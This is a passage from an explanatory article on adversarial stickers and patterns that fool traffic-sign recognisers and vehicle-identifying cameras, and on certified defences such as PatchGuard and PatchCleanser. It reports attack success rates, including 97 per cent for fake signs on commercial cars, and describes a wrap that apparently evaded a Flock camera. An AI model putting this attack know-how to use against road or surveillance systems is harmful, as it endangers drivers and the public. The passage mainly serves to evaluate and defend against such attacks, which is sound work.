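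The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square and drove two commercial cars of different brands past them on a sunny afternoon. One car's display showed a 5-kilometre-an-hour limit, and the other's showed a children-crossing sign. With ten drives in each scenario, the fakes succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Before each new run, the researchers moved the car away and checked that the sign was no longer in its memory, so earlier detections did not inflate this figure.

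The frame arithmetic predicts a gap like the one between 97 per cent here and 6.67 per cent for the hiding attacks. But the two experiments used different attacks and signs, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the cars' memories. Ma and colleagues tested only two cars and two kinds of sign, and did not try their fake stop signs on either car. They counted what appeared on the display, not whether the car braked.

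The braking tests took place only in a simulator. The simulated car stopped for the DiffSign fake in all ten runs, but never for fakes made by earlier methods, including SIB. The detector recognised the SIB fake only at close range, too late to affect the car's driving. A sign detected in a single frame may put a symbol on a dashboard without making a car stop.

Ma and colleagues also asked 121 people about the pictures. Only 21 per cent thought the DiffSign picture contained a real stop sign, compared with 90 per cent for an ordinary sign. But only 41 per cent thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life, so they did not blend in especially well.

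Another test compared the features that people and a detector need to recognise a stop sign. Ma and colleagues generated attack pictures from descriptions of a stop sign with one feature removed, and showed them to 100 people. Without the word STOP, people recognised a stop sign 19 per cent of the time, while the detector reported one in 82 per cent of the test images. Without the octagonal shape, the figures were 35 per cent for people and 62 per cent for the detector. The researchers conclude that people depend most on the text, and the detector more on shape and colour.

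This seems to reverse the usual contrast, in which people rely on shape and networks on local detail. But a stop sign is unusual because its text identifies it. There were only three pictures for each description, and the method had optimised all of them to fool the detector. The detector still reported a stop sign 54 per cent of the time with all the listed features removed, so these figures do not show what it relies on to recognise an ordinary sign.

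### A patterned car and a surveillance camera

The company Flock sells cameras that read number plates and identify vehicles by features such as make, colour and damage. On 7 August 2026, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, security researcher Bill Swearingen had a 2009 Toyota Yaris covered in brightly patterned vinyl wrap driven past a Flock camera. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock’s Cameras Couldn’t Tell*, Swearingen told TechCrunch that the camera recorded the vehicle but did not classify it as a car.

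TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes the system that produced the pattern. It tests a pattern on detection software, adjusts it if the software still finds the object, and tries again. Swearingen says he has run about 31 million tests and produced patterns that defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried. But in Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), he says that a pattern that beats one model often fails against others. The sign attacks also transferred poorly.

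The evidence about the Flock camera is weak. As Carscoops points out, it comes from a single test, and the video had not been released when the reports appeared. Swearingen was also raising money for a line of clothing with similar patterns. A convincing test would need the same car to pass the camera repeatedly, with and without the wrap, because a camera can also miss an unwrapped car.

A failure to classify the car could matter even if its number plate is legible. If the software looks for plates only on objects it has already classified as vehicles, the error would prevent every later step, but if it searches for plates separately, it could still identify the car. The demonstration does not show which of these happened. A fixed camera may also have only a few seconds to see a passing car, although other cameras on the same route would provide more chances.

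### What crash records can tell us

Attacks on individual functions are weak evidence of how safely a whole vehicle drives. The largest body of evidence on that comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In September 2026 the company published an analysis of 271 million driverless miles. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes its claim of 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. If those 841 crashes are an 82% reduction, they imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,026 for people driving the same distance. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports a larger difference for serious crashes.

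These are the company's own comparisons, and they depend on how it estimates what human drivers would have done. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, calls the results promising but says they need qualifying because of the method. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is more sceptical, because crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless vehicles than for human drivers. Still, both Waymo's analysis and the IIHS study found large differences in Waymo's favour.

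None of this measures resistance to altered signs. Like an average over common kinds of damage, the record reflects the conditions the cars met, and computed stickers are presumably very rare on real streets. A car could be seriously vulnerable to one pattern and never encounter it in 271 million miles. Waymo's cars also use radar, laser sensors and detailed maps, so their record can't be credited to image recognition alone, and it isn't evidence about the camera systems in the cars that Wang and colleagues tested.

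Investigators do not appear to have publicly traced any crash to a sign altered to fool a recogniser. This is some evidence that such attacks have not been a common cause of crashes. It is weaker evidence that they are harmless, because few people are likely to have tried them on public roads. Investigators could also miss such a case unless the car had saved its camera images and the labels it gave them.

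## Defences and what they can guarantee

A carmaker can try to make its recogniser resist attacks instead of relying on them staying rare. Some defences come with a proof that no sticker up to a stated size can change the label of a particular picture. Others have only done well against the attacks that researchers tried.

### Why resistance to small changes is not enough

Adversarial training usually alters each training picture as harmfully as possible within a limit, while keeping its correct label. The limit normally applies to every pixel value separately. If $\delta_i$ is the change to value $i$, the training allows

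$$\max_i |\delta_i| \leq \epsilon.$$

A sticker leaves $\delta_i$ at zero outside one region but can change the values inside it by any amount. If $\epsilon$ is 4/255, turning a black pixel white changes it by about 64 times the limit.

A sticker can also have a larger total effect. In the weighted sum with weights of size 0.01, moving every value of a colour picture by 4/255 raises the score by at most about 24, while a sticker over a sixteenth of the picture raised it by 47. Training a network only on small changes includes no pictures like that. Some of the resistance it gains may carry over to stickers, but the training doesn't guarantee it.

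### Limiting how many positions a sticker can affect

*PatchGuard* attributes the effect of stickers to two weaknesses in ordinary CNNs. In its tests on ImageNet, an optimised patch covering 3 per cent of the picture made ResNet-50 wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. The first weakness is that most positions in the final map have receptive fields large enough to include the patch, so the share of positions favouring a wrong label rose from 59.9 to 84.4 per cent. The second is that the network averages scores across positions, so the extremely high scores produced by the patch dominated the result.

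Small receptive fields deal with the first weakness. Along one side of the picture, each position's field starts $s$ pixels after its neighbour's. A field $r$ pixels wide overlaps a sticker $p$ pixels wide if it starts anywhere from $r-1$ pixels before the sticker to the sticker's last pixel, which is a stretch of $p+r-1$ pixels. The sticker can therefore affect at most

$$w = \left\lceil \frac{p+r-1}{s} \right\rceil$$

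positions along that side, where the brackets mean rounding up.

For example, the BagNet with 17-pixel fields has a stride of 8. A sticker 32 pixels across, or 2 per cent of the picture, can affect at most (32 + 17 − 1) ÷ 8 = 6 positions along each side, or 36 of the network's 676 positions (about 5 per cent). For ResNet-50, with fields of 483 pixels and a stride of 32, the formula gives 17 positions along each side. The final map is only 7 positions wide, so the sticker could affect every position.

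Capping the scores deals with the second weakness. Suppose the invented recogniser with 576 positions, where the sticker covered 36, now limits every score to between 0 and 4. The sticker can add at most 36 × 4 ÷ 576 = 0.25 to the logit for "speed limit", and it can lower the logit for "stop" from 2 to no less than 1.875. The recogniser therefore still answers "stop", whatever the sticker looks like. To change the label, a sticker would have to affect more than 192 positions, a third of the total.

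Evidence in real photographs is much less one-sided, and capping discards some of the evidence for the correct label. A defence called Clipped BagNet, which squeezes each score into the range from −1 to 1, correctly labels 49.5 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures but can guarantee the correct label for only 7.1 per cent of ImageNet pictures against any patch covering 2 per cent of the image.

*PatchGuard* instead deletes suspicious evidence. For each class, it finds the window of 6 by 6 positions with the highest total score, removes it and adds up the remaining scores. If a sticker produces very high scores for a wrong class, the window removed is the one under the sticker. Any other window removed must have scored at least as high as the sticker's, so the wrong class still has no more evidence than it had outside the sticker. The correct class can lose two windows, the one under the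 sticker and the one PatchGuard removes. If it would still beat every other class after losing both, wherever the sticker goes, the label is safe. PatchGuard raised accuracy on ordinary pictures to 54.6 per cent and the guaranteed share to 26.0 per cent.

The proof depends on the same locality that makes these networks very unlike people. Because a BagNet doesn't relate distant parts of an image to one another, it can't tell a bicycle from a picture of unconnected wheels, but a sticker on one wheel also can't affect the evidence from the other. A network that does relate distant parts loses that protection. People use wide arrangements and still ignore stickers, so the two abilities are compatible, but this kind of proof can't show that a network using wide arrangements also resists stickers.

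### Removing the sticker with masks

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) protects classifiers with receptive fields of any size. It covers parts of the picture with blank masks and compares the classifier's predictions. The masks overlap enough that at least one completely covers any sticker up to the expected size. If neighbouring masks start $s$ pixels apart and the sticker is $p$ pixels wide, each mask must be $p+s-1$ pixels wide. For a 32-pixel sticker in a picture 224 pixels across, 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels are enough.

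In the first round, the classifier labels 36 copies of the picture, each with a different mask. If all the labels agree, the method returns that label. Suppose a stickered stop sign is labelled "speed limit" in 34 copies, "stop" in the copy whose mask hides the sticker, and "yield" in a copy whose mask hides half of it. The second round checks each minority label by adding every mask in turn to that copy. The "stop" copy keeps its label under every added mask, so the method returns "stop". The "yield" copy changes to "stop" when an added mask hides the other half of the sticker, so the method rejects "yield". If no minority label passes this check, the method returns the majority label.

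A certificate is a proof that this procedure gives the correct label for a particular picture with any permitted sticker. To issue one, the researchers take the picture without a sticker and check that the classifier $F$ gives the correct label $y$ under every pair of masks:

$$F(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = y \quad \text{for all masks } m_0, m_1.$$

Here $\odot$ means covering the picture $x$ with a mask. With 36 masks there are 666 combinations, counting each mask by itself.

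If all 666 answers are correct, no sticker that fits behind one mask can cause an error. One first-round mask hides the sticker and gives the correct label, so the copies can't all agree on a wrong one. A wrong minority label fails the second round, because some added mask hides the sticker and restores the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, the copy that hides the sticker passes the second round, because added masks only cover parts of a clean picture and the label stays correct. The proof holds whatever is printed on the sticker, including handwritten words and computed patterns.

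The method needs a classifier that stays accurate under occlusion, because one wrong prediction out of 666 rules out a certificate. Two masks can hide about 16 per cent of the picture and may cover a small object completely. Certified accuracy, the share of test pictures with both a correct label and a certificate, was generally higher for larger objects.

### Accuracy and computing cost

The table shows results on ImageNet for a single square sticker that covers 2 per cent of the picture and can be anywhere in it. Ordinary accuracy is measured on pictures without a sticker, with the defence switched on. Greedy Cutout is a training method from *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023).

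| Defence | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5 | 7.1 |
| PatchGuard with BagNet | 54.6 | 26.0 |
| PatchCleanser with ResNet | 81.6 | 53.0 |
| PatchCleanser with ViT | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| PatchCleanser with ViT and Greedy Cutout | 82.4 | 64.9 |

The same ViT without any defence scored 84.8 per cent, so PatchCleanser lowers ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. With ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes instead of 1,000, its certified accuracy was 96.4 per cent.

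*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher certified figure, 75.5 per cent, with only one round of masks. Exactly six masks fully cover each possible sticker. If the answers for the masked copies disagree, the method returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if there is none. The published proofs cover where the masks go, but they do not show that this vote always finds the correct label. A sticker might leave the correct label on seven copies, the six that hide it and one other, and put the same wrong label on all the rest. The majority rule would then return the wrong label. The figure is therefore not the same kind of guarantee as PatchCleanser's.

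PatchCleanser's check requires a clean picture and its correct label, and a car on the road has neither. Using the classifier's own answer instead of the correct label doesn't help if a sticker has already fooled the classifier, because the answer changes when a mask hides the sticker. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gets round this by using up to four masks at once, assuming that the picture carries at most one sticker. In a test with stickers 16 pixels across, it returned a correct, certified label for 35.1 per cent of the ImageNet pictures that had fooled the classifier. Its check is stricter, which lowers certified accuracy on clean pictures. For 32-pixel stickers, that accuracy was 39.5 per cent, compared with 53.4 per cent for PatchCURE, an earlier masking defence.

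Masking is also slow. In Xiang's tests, an undefended ViT took 17 milliseconds per picture, and PatchCleanser with 36 masks took 672. A camera that films 20 frames a second leaves 50 milliseconds to process each one. Using only four masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds, but each mask had to be larger, and certified accuracy fell to 44.3 per cent. Xiang and colleagues suggest processing only some of the frames or running the masked copies in parallel.

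*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) offers a compromise between speed and certified accuracy by making the size of the receptive field adjustable. Its network extracts features once, using small receptive fields, and then masks those features instead of the picture. The fastest versions run at about the speed of an undefended model. Their certified accuracy is at least 18 percentage points higher than that of earlier fast defences, but well below PatchCleanser's.

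### Training with erased regions and with stickers

Certification depends on the network classifying masked pictures correctly, so erasing parts of the training pictures should help. Xiang and colleagues tested this with Cutout, which blanks out random squares during training. On ImageNet it raised certified accuracy from 41.6 to 53.0 per cent for a ResNet, but only from 59.4 to 62.1 per cent for a ViT, which already handled missing regions better. The effect was largest on photographs of house numbers, where the ResNet's certified accuracy rose from 0.9 to 65.3 per cent. A digit has few redundant parts, so a network that has never seen partly covered digits will fail on at least one pair of masks for nearly every picture.

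Traffic signs have the same problem. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to 43 types of German sign, with stickers covering 2.4 per cent of the picture. After normal training, a small CNN and a ResNet-50 labelled at least 97.9 per cent of the ordinary pictures correctly, but their certified accuracy was only 1.7 and 4.8 per cent respectively. The small CNN mislabelled about 3 per cent of pictures when a single mask was near the edge, and 50 to 59 per cent when it was over the centre. None of the 651 speed limit signs in the test was certified for that network.

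The researchers then trained both networks on pictures covered by pairs of the defence's masks, with extra masks near the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5 and 60.0 per cent, and ordinary accuracy with the defence fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Such training has limits. If a mask completely hides the first digit of a 35 sign, nothing else on the sign distinguishes it from 45. A network that still identifies the sign correctly may be using a clue specific to the dataset, such as the background, which would not help on another road.

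Erasing regions in training images teaches a network to cope with missing evidence, but a sticker also adds false evidence. When Saxena and colleagues attacked the networks without the masking defence, the new training raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.6 to 80.7 per cent but lowered the small CNN's from 76.1 to 70.0 per cent. Mixing pieces of different pictures adds false evidence during training. This has made transformers more tolerant of missing patches, but Xiang and colleagues left open how it affects certificates.

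A more direct approach is adversarial training on patches. At each step, a search finds a sticker that fools the current network, and the network then trains on the stickered picture with its correct label. The network learns to resist the stickers that the search finds, which may not include the worst ones. *PatchGuard* uses a related method that needs no search. During training, it removes the window with the most evidence for the correct class, because that is roughly the damage its proof has to allow for. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy from 13.3 to 26.0 per cent and left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged.

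### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the stickers its designers allowed for. On a sign 75 centimetres wide that fills the picture, a square covering 2 per cent is about 11 centimetres across. The black rectangle that Etim and Szefer found most effective covered 20 per cent of the sign. PatchCleanser can allow for larger stickers by using larger masks, but its certified accuracy on ImageNet falls to 46.1 per cent for a sticker 64 pixels across and 20.5 per cent for one 112 pixels across, which covers a quarter of the picture.

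Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of stickers. In a smaller test on 500 pictures, it was 68.2 per cent for one square covering 1 per cent of the picture and 49.8 per cent for a sticker that could be any rectangle of that area. It was 63.2 per cent for one square covering 2 per cent, and 45.8 per cent for two separate squares covering 1 per cent each. Guarding against two stickers requires correct answers under every combination of four masks. Zhou and colleagues report that neither of the two defences they compared with MRCert could certify any picture against two stickers 48 pixels across. The stop sign that Eykholt and colleagues altered had several separate stickers, so a certificate for one small sticker would not have covered it.

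Masks can't help with a patterned wrap over a whole car, because a mask large enough to hide the pattern would also hide the car. The proofs also hold only if every pixel outside the sticker stays the same. A real sticker may slightly alter the rest of the picture by reflecting light onto its surroundings or causing the camera to change its exposure.

Most of this work concerns classifiers that give one label to a picture. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser to pictures with several labels. When a detector passes crops to a classifier, however, a sticker can cause an error in the detector before the classifier receives a crop. Certified defences for detectors exist, but a classifier's certificate covers neither the detector in front of it nor a car's memory of signs from earlier frames.

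Some defences guarantee that they will detect a sticker but not that they will recover the correct label, which is harder to prove. One of these, Minority Reports, reached a certified figure of 74.3 per cent on ImageNet but lost some ordinary accuracy. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee to some pictures that the classifier mislabels or labels inconsistently under different masks. A warning may be enough if a driver can take over, but in a driverless car an attacker could use stickers to trigger warnings repeatedly and leave the car without a label it can rely on.

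### Testing a claim of robustness

Defences without a proof need testing against attackers who know how they work. *PatchGuard* describes two early defences that tried to find the sticker and remove it or smooth it over, and both failed once attackers took them into account. An attack can also expose a gap in earlier tests without being designed around the defence. In *IAP* (2025), the best older attack succeeded 11.6 per cent of the time against a defence called SAC, while a new attack using hard-to-see patches succeeded every time. SAC has to locate the patch first, so it may have depended on patches being conspicuous.

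Xiang and colleagues show how much a result can depend on the attacker's effort. When they attacked PatchCleanser on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, its accuracy was 77.2 per cent with one position and 100 steps of optimisation, and 69.9 per cent with ten positions and 200 steps. No permitted sticker can push accuracy on those pictures below the certified 63.6 per cent. Saxena and colleagues measured 85.7 per cent for their best network under attack, but they used stickers computed for the undefended network. An attack adapted to the masks could lower that figure, though not below the certified 60.0 per cent.

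All of Saxena's stickers were digital. A physical trial would need repeated runs with printed stickers on real signs, filmed at different distances, angles and speeds and in different light. It should also include the unaltered sign and plain stickers of the same size in the same position. To support a claim about a car, the trial has to use the complete system and record how the car drives as well as what it displays.

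People should label the same pictures as the recogniser, under matching conditions. If they can't read a sign under a sticker either, the picture may not show enough to identify it, in which case a better recogniser would not help. Testing people on the masked German signs would be especially useful, because it would show how many of the 40 per cent without a certificate it is possible to recognise.
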